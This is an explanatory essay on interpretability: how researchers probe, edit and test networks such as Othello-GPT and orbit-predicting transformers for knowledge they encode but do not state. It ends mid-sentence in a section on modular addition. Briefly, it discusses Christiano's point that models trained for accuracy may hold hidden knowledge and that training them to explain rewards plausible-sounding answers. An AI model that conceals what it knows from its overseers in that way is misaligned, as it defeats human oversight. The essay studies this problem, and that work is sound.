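# Inspecting what a trained model knows when it predicts but does not explain

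## What it means to inspect knowledge that a model has not explained

A predictive model uses data to estimate something its users have not yet observed, such as the next word of a text, tomorrow's position of a planet, or the shape of a protein. Most such models are now neural networks. Training adjusts the numbers stored in a network, often billions of them, until its outputs match recorded answers, but doesn't require the network to give reasons for those outputs. The people who train a network can therefore get very accurate predictions from it without knowing much about what it has learned. Interpretability research tries to find out, mainly by studying the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input.

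In 2020 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano illustrated the problem with a model that predicts very well what a person called Alice will say next. The model may do this by representing in detail what Alice is thinking. Its users can improve it by comparing its predictions with her actual words, but they cannot ask it what she is thinking, because it outputs only her speech. At most they can ask what she would say under various conditions and draw their own inferences.

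Christiano called facts like Alice's next sentence accessible and facts like her thoughts inaccessible, and defined accessibility by two mechanisms. The first is direct checking, in which people verify a fact themselves with the help of other accessible facts. They can check a claim about what Alice will do. With randomised experiments they can also check, up to chance, what she would do in conditions they can create, but not in conditions they can't. The second is transfer. If the simplest model that outputs some accessible fact also outputs other facts, those count as accessible too. For example, if the simplest way to predict tomorrow were a complete physical simulation, running it for longer might predict next year. Accessible information is the smallest set closed under both mechanisms, and everything else is inaccessible.

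Christiano was unsure how far transfer reaches, even for long-range forecasts, and expected it to fail for Alice's thoughts. The simplest predictor of her speech may well contain a working model of her mind. To describe that mind in words it would need extra machinery, and predicting speech does not require the extra machinery. Three more of Christiano's pairs have the same shape:

- what a financial statement shows, and how much money its owner really has;
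- whether someone is coughing, and what is happening in their immune system;
- what appears on a computer screen, and whether an intruder controls the computer.

In each pair, a model that tracks the inaccessible fact will predict the accessible one better, so training for accuracy can give the model knowledge that never appears in its outputs. Researchers use "latent knowledge" to mean information that a model encodes and can use, whether or not it appears in the outputs, and "elicitation" to mean any method for getting that information into a form people can use.

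Someone might still recover inaccessible knowledge by examining the network and finding its representation of Alice's thoughts. In 2020 Christiano listed even a crude understanding of a network's internals as a possible remedy, but he knew of no concrete proposal for getting enough of that understanding. The more obvious remedy is to train the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts, but this rewards whatever answers seem right to the trainer.

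### Four claims in one word

When people say that a model understands X, they may mean any of four things. The first is that the model predicts well where X matters. The second is that X is decodable, meaning that a researcher can work it out from the model's activations by a simple calculation. The third is that the model uses X in its own computation, so that changing its internal record of X changes the output to match. The fourth is that a person can grasp what the model has learned well enough to state it, apply it to a new case or teach it.

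In practice, a model can predict well using a method that doesn't involve X. Its activations can also contain X as a by-product that no later step uses. And X can drive every output even though nobody has a concept for it, in which case researchers may find the numbers that matter without knowing what they represent.

Statisticians argued over part of this before neural networks dominated prediction. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, distinguished between using data to predict future responses and using it to learn about how nature produces them. One culture of statisticians assumes a form for nature's process and estimates its parameters. The other, which Breiman wanted more colleagues to join, treats the process as unknown and judges an algorithm by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman also warned that conclusions from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, and that models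 which fit equally well can give different pictures of nature's mechanism. This applies to neural networks too, so someone who decodes a network learns how it predicts but needs separate evidence that the world works the same way.

The two goals can even conflict. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, starts from the standard breakdown of a prediction's expected squared error:

expected error = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂)

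Var(Y) is noise that no model can remove. Bias is the error from giving the model the wrong form, and Var(f̂) is the error from estimating the model f̂ on a limited sample. Someone who wants to explain mainly tries to keep bias down, because a biased model misdescribes the causes, while someone who wants to predict cares only about the total error. Leaving out a real but weak cause adds a little error from bias and can reduce variance by more, so a model that omits a real cause sometimes predicts better than the correct one. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the true mechanism. *AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) gives a small example from chemistry, in which two different sets of binding rates predict the same amount bound at equilibrium. Only someone who understands why the predictions agree knows when to take the measurement that would distinguish the two sets.

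In 1988, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, defined three grades of machine learning, which *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) restates. Weak learning improves performance with data. Strong learning also outputs what it has learned as symbols that people can read. Ultra-strong learning further requires that people who receive the explanation do measurably better on new cases than people who studied the examples by themselves. Readable output does not guarantee this improvement. The same paper compared people who learned alone, with explanations from a language-model pipeline, or with concise explanations by experts. The generated explanations did not yet suffice for teaching, and the quality scores that language models gave did not track what people learned.

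### The tools

In behavioural tests, researchers vary a model's inputs and compare its outputs with what a proposed account of the model implies, without examining the network's internals. They may use held-out data, data from conditions unlike the training set (a distribution shift), or the inductive bias probe, which tests what kind of rule a model adopts when it extrapolates from little data. Such tests measure predictive skill directly. They can refute an account of the mechanism, but they cannot distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same outputs.

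A probe is a simple classifier or regression that estimates a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Researchers run the network on many inputs for which they know the quantity, record the activations at some layer, train the probe on part of the recordings and score it on the rest. A linear probe computes only weighted sums, so its success means the quantity corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A nonlinear probe is a small network and can detect more complex encodings. For both kinds, researchers must choose the quantity in advance and supply correct labels.

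Researchers can test whether a model uses information by changing its activations, letting the rest of the computation run, and checking whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property. First, the activations must carry information about the property, which a probe can show. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. Third, the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. If researchers insert the activity that goes with the property into a case that lacks it, the model should become predictably more likely to treat the case as having it.

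Sparse autoencoders are useful when nobody knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the model's activations as a few active features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. People then look at the inputs that activate a feature and try to name it. The method needs no labels, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it still relies on theoretical assumptions. It assumes that the network's concepts are sparse (few are active at once) and combine linearly, and some common designs also assume that weakly active features are rarely important. Where those assumptions fail, the features may look clear but misrepresent the network's concepts.

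The remaining tool is to ask the model how it made a prediction. This works only with models that output language. The answer is also an output, so people have to check it by other means before they can treat it as a report of the computation.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known example is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap opposing discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can therefore change squares some distance away, and whether it is legal depends on the colours already on the board.

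*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small eight-layer GPT-type network trained to predict the next move in Othello. Its vocabulary has 60 entries, one for each playable square (the four central squares start full). It received no information about the board or the rules, not even that C4 is below B4. It can output only squares, so no one can ask it about the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal play, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorization does not explain this result, because the error rose only to 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one of the four possible openings, a quarter of the game tree.

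Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of the random network. They concluded that the network encodes the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

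That second half turned out to depend on the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network but labelled each square as mine, yours or empty, relative to the player about to move. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as high as 99.6%. The network had encoded the board in a simple way, but relative to the player rather than by colour, as a person looking at the board would describe it. A linear probe can't convert one to the other, because a disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move, and no weighted sum can express that kind of either-or. A nonlinear probe can do the conversion itself.

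Both teams edited the network's internal board to test whether the network uses it, since decoding the board does not establish this. Li and colleagues picked one square in a game in progress and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square matched its new state. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also draw on earlier, unedited activations and partly restore the old board. If the altered board allowed N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted as errors the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors against the altered board after the edit, compared with 2.68 without it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. These impossible boards matter most because the network cannot have picked up the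 right answers for them from any game in its training data.

With the relative categories, the edit becomes a single addition, x′ = x + αd, where x is the activation vector, d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α is a scaling factor. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors for flipped discs and 0.02 for erased ones, which matched or beat the more laborious method. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks with more than one world model (an internal representation of the state and rules of what a network predicts). It repeated such edits in one setting using probes from another, and these steered the predicted moves nearly as well as the matching probes.

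*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper that many layers read from and write to. A single layer can be enough to read a world model, but controlling it may require edits at several layers.

Even with perfect information about the task, this well-confirmed explanation covers only part of what the network does. If the network always worked out the board first and then used it to find the legal moves, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about move 30 on, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves at the earlier layer, and more often as the game neared its end. Yet edits to the network's internal board still steered late-game predictions, with 0.112 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits and that some late positions allow a shortcut, for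 instance because nearly every empty square is then a legal move.

### What a successful probe leaves open

The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board from any activations that preserve the moves, even if the network had not. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* raises this doubt about the first, nonlinear probes. The comparison with a random network partly answers it, because the same kind of probe failed there. The later linear result is stronger evidence, because a linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations and has little capacity to work out the board from the moves.

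A different worry is that a high score may reflect something much simpler than the quantity of interest. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read every score R between two reference points: a floor F, the score that a predictor reaches from simple facts about the input, and a ceiling C, the best score that the full input allows. The distance between them is the headroom, and the probe's share of it is

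U = (R − F) / (C − F)

For Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1. Garg's floor is the accuracy of a predictor that is given who placed each disc, where, and when, but does not compute which discs flipped. It gets about 80% of squares right. The table compares the original accuracies with Garg's, which are lower partly because Garg trained the probes on fewer positions.

| Probe | Best accuracy, Nanda and colleagues | Accuracy, Garg | Floor without flips | Share of headroom |
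|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% | 74% | 80% | −30% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.7% | 89% | 80% | 45% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% | 99% | 81% | 92% |

An accuracy of 74% is lower than one would get by just remembering who placed each disc. The relative reading easily beats that baseline, and it is the strongest correlational evidence that the network tracks flips.

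Garg applied the same method to probes that read geographical coordinates from the activations of Llama-2, a language model, when it processes place names. For places around the world, spelling alone explains 61% of the variation in location, and the probe on the largest model explains 91%. Within New York City, spelling explains 33% and the same model's probe explains 36%, a difference within the margin of error. The probe's result therefore doesn't show whether the model has a map of New York.

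A score of this kind does not show that a model uses what a probe finds. Garg states that the method only determines how strongly a correlation counts as evidence before anyone intervenes. Probes also do not find what nobody thought to label, which is the larger limitation in fields where people do not already know the answer.

### Whether people could understand what they find

Using any of these tools assumes that a network contains something to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend that assumption against the view that a network is an oracle whose track record is the only reason to trust it. They argue that a network that succeeds on new data must have picked up regularities in the world that its data reflect, and that the internal steps from input to output are then an implicit explanation of its behaviour. An interpretability researcher's account of those steps can be right or wrong.

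An explanation of a model can be faithful in two ways. It is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. For example, an ordinary program that updates an Othello board after each move would produce the same outputs as Othello-GPT in almost every case. But it would be a false description of the network, because the network has eight layers and cannot work through 60 moves one after another.

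Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that what a network has learned may be disappointing, because some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb. They also hold that no explanation is best for every purpose, because someone who wants a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to nudge its output.

Some of the concepts a machine uses are ones people already have, and others are new to people but can be taught with effort. The harder problem is "alien concepts," which would matter to the machine's computation but which no explanation could convey to a person. If a network relied heavily on them, researchers could show that certain activations drive its predictions but could not understand the concepts involved.

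Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a conjecture about intelligences that hold implicit explanatory knowledge. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to such an intelligence's behaviour, provided the intelligence falls within some class of explanatory complexity. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi model the idea on computation, where any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and they assume people have unlimited time, good explanations and external memory. They think interpretability can succeed only if the weak form is true, but they do not argue for the principle and leave others to prove or refute it.

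The strong form is hard to test because nobody has defined the complexity class, so a defender could say that any counterexample falls outside it. Individual cases can support or weaken the weak form once someone says how to measure "most". Othello-GPT supports it only slightly, because the researchers knew the rules of the game and could write a program to compute the quantity they were looking for. A chess program stronger than any grandmaster, or a network that finds things in eye photographs that specialists do not see, is a harder test. Failure on such a network would still be ambiguous, because the concept might be alien or the researchers might be looking for the wrong distinction, such as black and white pieces in a network that distinguishes the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

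## Networks trained on planetary orbits, and whether they find Newton's law

In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Flint (2020) imagined a civilisation that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics, so that, unlike in Othello, nobody knows the rules. Its astronomers train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and the network accurately predicts the positions many days ahead. These predictions are enough for anyone who only wants to know where the planets will be. But to find out why the planets move as they do, people have only the network's weights, perhaps billions of them, and can't read a law of gravity off those.

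Flint presumed that the network had "in some sense discovered Newtonian mechanics", because that is surely the most compact way to predict the planets' positions far into the future. If so, the law is latent knowledge, and the remaining problem is eliciting it. Flint thought this would be hard because training a network to describe the law would reward answers that merely sound plausible, as Christiano had warned.

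One reader called the presumption unrealistic. Astronomers have predicted positions in the sky since ancient times with models that contain no law of gravity, so a network could too. The reader also doubted that Newtonian mechanics is the most compact method. That doubt is reasonable for a handful of planets. Johannes Kepler showed in the seventeenth century that each orbit can be described as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. A few numbers per planet are enough to fix its path as long as the planets barely disturb one another. Newton's law shortens the description more when it also has to cover moons, comets and other stars, none of which appear in Flint's training data.

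Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give a case in which perfect prediction cannot identify the law at all. They compare two laws for the acceleration a of a body at position q, measured from a fixed centre:

- inverse-square attraction: a = −q/|q|³
- linear attraction, like a spring's: a = −q

At distance 1 both accelerations equal 1, so a body that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 follows the same circle at the same speed under either law. No recording of that orbit, however long or precise, can show which law produced it. Releasing the body from rest at distance 2 distinguishes the laws, because the initial acceleration is 1/4 under the first and 2 under the second. In one example with a noisy instrument, 16 releases reduce the chance of picking the wrong law to 0.3%, while repeating the circular orbit any number of times leaves it at 50%.

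Astronomers cannot release planets from rest, but they can observe orbits of other shapes and sizes. Under the spring-like law, the centre of attraction is at the middle of each ellipse instead of at a focus, and orbits of all sizes take the same time. Data on many elongated orbits therefore favour Newton's law over the spring-like one. Experiments are needed to show whether a network trained on such data comes to use Newton's law.

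### A network trained on simulated solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a version of Flint's experiment with a law they knew. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The orbits ranged from nearly circular to very elongated, in proportions based on known planets around other stars. They modeled only the star's pull on each planet, because planets pull on one another so weakly.

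The researchers turned each system into a sequence of positions, recorded every week or every six months. Their network was a transformer, the type behind most language models, and it read and predicted tokens, which are items from a fixed list. They therefore divided each axis of the map into 7,000 bins and gave the network bin numbers instead of coordinates. The map ran from −50 to 50 AU (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so each bin was about 0.014 AU wide, or roughly 2 million kilometres. They also tried plain coordinates, but bins worked better.

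The transformer had 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Its training data contained 20 billion tokens and included no masses, velocities or forces. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² above 0.9999). One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times lower than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times lower.

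### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested how the transformer generalises from a few examples. They chose this over probing its activations for Newton's law because a probe can't show what a network uses. A physicist who knows Newtonian mechanics and sees a few measurements of some new quantity will guess that it depends on the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies, because these make up the Newtonian state and determine what happens next. If the transformer had learned the same world model, it should have the same inductive bias.

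The inductive bias probe for orbits has five steps:

1. Invent 100 small tasks. In each one the correct output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the Newtonian state, with new weights every time, and the task supplies 100 labelled examples.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on each task, which means continuing its training on those examples.
3. Have all 100 copies predict outputs for the same new inputs.
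4. For many pairs of inputs, measure how similar the predictions are across the copies.
5. Repeat this with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state in place of the sequence of positions, and compare the two.

In the orbit experiment, the similarity between inputs xᵢ and xⱼ is

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −average over tasks of [m(xᵢ) − m(xⱼ)]²

where m is the copy trained on a given task. A value near zero means that the copies nearly always treat the two inputs alike. The probe does not score the predictions as right or wrong, because 100 examples leave several reasonable ways to extrapolate. It checks whether the transformer treats two inputs alike when the oracle does. A plot of one similarity against the other would then follow a diagonal line.

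The transformer's plot was far from the diagonal. The model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

When there are finitely many states and each output is 0 or 1, two scores replace the plot. R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is the probability that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is the probability that two inputs in different states get different predictions. Suppose inputs a and b are in state 1, and inputs c and d are in state 2. Each state can be labelled 0 or 1, which gives four possible tasks. The table shows the predictions of a learner that uses the state correctly and of one that wrongly places c in state 1.

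| Labels of states 1 and 2 | Correct learner: a, b, c, d | Mistaken learner: a, b, c, d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Two pairs share a state (a with b, and c with d), giving eight comparisons over the four tasks. The correct learner's predictions match in all eight, for an R-IB of 1, while the mistaken learner's match in six, for an R-IB of 0.75. The other four pairs have different states, giving 16 comparisons. The correct learner's predictions differ in eight, for a D-IB of 0.5, the highest possible score here because half the tasks give both states the same label. The mistaken learner's predictions differ in four, for a D-IB of 0.25. Both scores are necessary because a learner that always answers 0 gets a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0. Vafa and colleagues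 report the scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, although one sentence in their appendix reverses the scale.

On Othello, where two inputs share a state if they lead to the same board, a trained transformer scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. A copy without that training scored higher on both, at 0.71 and 0.84, although 99.9% of the trained network's top moves were legal. This is partly because the trained networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. On a much simpler problem, a walker moving along a line of five positions, a trained transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. These scores are compatible with the edits to Othello-GPT's internal board. The edits showed what that network uses to choose a move, while the inductive bias probe tests what a network carries over to new tasks.

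### Forces, and the formulas that fit them

A more concrete test was to fine-tune the orbit transformer to output forces. Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. The Earth's mass is about 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg, the Sun's is 2.0 × 10³⁰ kg and the distance is 1.5 × 10¹¹ m, so the force is about 3.6 × 10²² newtons. At twice the distance r² is four times as large, and the force falls to a quarter, about 8.9 × 10²¹ newtons.

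Vafa and colleagues first gave the transformer the true forces at 1% of the positions of our solar system's eight planets. It predicted the forces at the remaining positions poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the magnitude of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short and accurate formula, to its predictions. The formulas could combine the two masses and the distance using addition, multiplication, inverses, sines, cosines and exponentials. They ran the search on five random samples of the predictions and called each sample a galaxy.

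| Sample | Formula for F, up to a constant | Effect of doubling the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² | Falls to a quarter |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) | Erratic |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | None |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | None |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Rises or falls, depending on r |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | None |

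Three of the formulas don't contain the distance, and their values always fall between 0.54 and 1, so the strongest force they can give is less than twice the weakest. The simulated orbits ranged in size (half the length of each ellipse) from 0.3 to 42 AU. Under Newton's law, that difference alone changes the force by a factor of (42/0.3)², or 19,600.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. Since one fine-tuned network produced all five samples, a simpler reading is that its predictions follow no short formula. Symbolic regression still returns its best-scoring formula, which changes with the sample.

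The control was a very simple oracle that received the true states and predicted from the two most similar labelled cases. Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the procedure can find the law when the predictions obey it. However, the true states included the planet's mass, which the transformer could not have worked out from the recorded positions it was given. A planet's mass cancels out of its own equation of motion and, in these simulations, does not affect any other body.

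The difficulty of inferring both masses from the orbits does not seem to explain the failure. The fine-tuning data included two labelled moments from every test system, and anyone who knew the law could use them to calculate the product m₁m₂. Vafa and colleagues also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies visibly move and both masses can be inferred from their paths. The results were nearly the same, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁e^(−r).

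They also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), whose training text surely included Newton's law many times. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions and the strength of the force at ten of them, labelled only as "outcome". The models' estimates for the other positions were mostly poor. They could have stated the law if asked, but they did not apply it to these numbers.

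### What changes when the inputs change

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the failure comes from how the transformer received its data. Each of the 7,000 bins has its own embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents it inside the network. These numbers start out random, so the embeddings of neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

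Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on the embeddings of the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released. The best probes recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit plotted from the probes' estimates breaks up into four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good spatial map can't compute distances, and therefore can't compute gravity. They concede that the map might exist in a nonlinear form. The transformer's very accurate predictions suggest that its later layers handle position more precisely than the embeddings do.

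To find out when a good map appears, they trained small transformers on points moving back and forth along a line. The probe's error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to compensate. At the scale of the original experiment, extra data helped less and less, while a reduction from 7,000 bins to 128 helped a great deal. But bins that are too wide make the predictions themselves coarse.

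Plain coordinates avoid the problem because the inputs already form a map. But with coordinates, small errors can grow when the network predicts a long stretch of an orbit, because it uses each prediction as the next input. The predicted planet can end up falling into the Sun or flying off. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, coordinates did better than bins for every amount of training data they tried. Without noise, coordinates could do worse than bins when data were plentiful, which may be why Vafa and colleagues preferred bins.

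Even then, the network did not represent forces precisely. How precisely it represented them depended on the context length, the number of past positions it can use for each prediction. Liu and colleagues probed all the layers of two networks for the components and strength of the force, and for the measurements of the ellipse, such as its length, width and the direction of its long axis. The table gives the approximate R² of the best probes.

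| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given 100 positions, the network apparently fits an ellipse to the path so far and continues it, as Kepler might have done, but given only two, it computes something like Newton's gravitational force. One caption in the paper's appendix reverses this relationship, but the main text and the passage accompanying the caption agree with the table.

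The physics also supports the table. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² a(t)

The first two terms repeat the planet's last step, and the third bends the path according to the acceleration a, which is proportional to the force. A network given only two positions must therefore compute something very close to a to predict accurately. This makes the high score for forces less surprising, and weaker as evidence of a law. Every orbit in these simulations also had the same star, so the force depended only on the planet's position. A network could do well by learning how sharply paths bend at each place, without representing mass. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes for this result. They did not repeat the inductive bias probe or edit the activations to test whether the predictions would change accordingly.

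Liu and colleagues' most important result for Flint's presumption is that the networks with longer contexts, which fit ellipses, made smaller errors over long stretches of orbit. They attribute this to the ellipse method being less sensitive to noise. Astronomers who chose their network by its predictions would have kept the one that fits ellipses. Training for accuracy leads away from the mechanism here, as in Shmueli's example of a wrong model that predicts better than the right one.

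Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins and a transformer of nearly the same size, and looked for other ways to improve the model. In one version, the network predicts how each planet moves relative to its star, and an additional training objective makes it predict how its own internal state for that planet will change. They fine-tuned each version on 25 force labels per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average over 16 cases rose from 0.337 for the plain transformer to 0.544 for the improved one. They trained each version only once, and the result is still poor, since a cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an error of 57 degrees and the true force always points towards the star.

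The version that learned forces best had more than twice the error on ordinary orbits of another version, which computes interactions between pairs of bodies. So even among closely related networks, better forecasts don't guarantee that a network has learned forces better.

### Earlier networks with mechanics built in

Researchers had already recovered Newton's law from neural networks, but they had built much of the answer into the network. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) used graph networks, which treat each body as a node and each pair of bodies as a connection. One part of the network computes a list of numbers, called a "message", for each connection. Another part computes each body's acceleration from the sum of the messages that reach it. This has the same structure as Newtonian mechanics, in which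 a body's acceleration depends on the sum of the forces from all the others.

The network's structure alone did not make the forces readable. Cranmer and colleagues took the message components that varied most and checked how well the true forces accounted for them. For inverse-square attraction in two dimensions, messages of 100 numbers gave an R² of 0.004. Penalising the network for large messages shrank most of the numbers towards zero and raised the R² to 0.990. The penalised networks also predicted best in most cases.

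They then applied symbolic regression to the messages. For inverse-square attraction in three dimensions, one search returned

(0.021 Δx m₂ − 0.077 Δy m₂) / r³

where Δx and Δy are the separations of the two bodies along two axes. A separation divided by r³ shrinks as 1/r², so this is the inverse-square law as seen from a rotated set of axes.

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues moved from simulations to the real solar system, training a graph network on 30 years of NASA data for 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The network was not given the masses. It had one adjustable number per body and divided the total force on the body by that number to get its acceleration, which imposes Newton's second law, F = ma. It also had to make the forces between two bodies equal and opposite, as Newton's third law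 requires.

After training, the network's estimates of the masses were off by about 9% on average. The estimates were worst for bodies that barely influence the others, because their masses have little effect on the data. Symbolic regression tested more than 100 million formulas for the force, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law of gravitation. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the learned force with this formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network did.

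Of these studies, this one came closest to what Flint's astronomers want, a readable law from real observations. But it built in Newton's second and third laws, which those astronomers would not have had.

### If nobody had known the law

The force test of Vafa and colleagues would also have been impossible in Flint's world, because it needs correct forces as labels. The inductive bias probe only needs someone to propose a state, and the proposal can be wrong. Kepler's contemporaries could have tried the size and shape of each ellipse, or positions and velocities, and compared how well each candidate accounts for how the network generalises. A low score would have ruled out a candidate without suggesting a better one. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and hope for methods that construct the network's world model automatically.

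The experiments with context length also depended, less obviously, on already knowing Newtonian mechanics. Liu and colleagues tried a context of two positions because they knew that in Newtonian mechanics the next position follows from the last two. An astronomer who knew only Kepler's work would not have had this reason to shorten the context, especially since the shorter context made the predictions worse. Probes for ellipses would have scored 0.998, and the astronomer might well have stopped there, having described the network correctly without finding a law of gravity.

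The astronomer could also have estimated a planet's acceleration from three successive positions, without knowing any law, and compared it with the planet's distance from the Sun. For a single planet on an elongated orbit, that comparison gives the inverse-square rule directly. The discovery would then have come from the data, and the network would have contributed little.

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue, based on the orbit transformer, that no method can extract a mechanism the model never learned. They want researchers to build networks around reusable mechanisms from the start instead of searching for explanations after training. Results from the graph networks support this view. The work of Liu and colleagues supports it in part, because forces became precisely readable only after a change to the network. But their long-context network also had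 a compact, accurate and readable description of orbits, which shows that a network can lack Newton's law without relying on a jumble of shortcuts.

Cranmer and colleagues also tried their method on a problem for which nobody knew the formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how dense the matter around a halo is from the halos nearby. They trained a graph network on 215,854 simulated halos and extracted a formula from it. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed one. When they left the densest fifth of the halos out of the training data and tested on those, the network's error was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.089. Parts of the formula make physical sense, such as the greater influence of closer halos. Other parts were less clear, and Cranmer and colleagues left their interpretation to later work.

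Researchers can also test discovery by inventing the physics. Wiemann (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, built 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, such as gravity that follows a fractional power of distance or hidden particles that act like dark matter, so a language model can't pass by recalling Newton's law. The model proposes experiments over several rounds and receives the resulting paths, then submits an explanation in words and a program that implements the law. In May 2026 the strongest of eleven models passed only half of the worlds, and the models consistently failed where they had to infer something hidden. These models can choose informative experiments, as Yuan and Liu recommend, and state their conclusions in words, which the orbit transformer could not do. Wiemann can also check every answer against the law that generated the world, which nobody in Flint's civilisation could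 have done.

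## Very small networks and how far complete understanding has got

Nobody has explained from start to finish how the orbit transformer computes a prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations, have come closest to complete explanations with much smaller networks that do simple tasks.

The standard example of success is a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained this network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its single layer has attention heads that combine information about the two numbers and 512 neurons that process the result. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers and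 picks the one with the highest score.

The network first memorised the training pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". The network must have found a general method of adding, and Nanda and colleagues worked out that method from its weights.

### Addition by rotation

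The network turns addition into rotation around a circle, at several frequencies. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The method has four steps:

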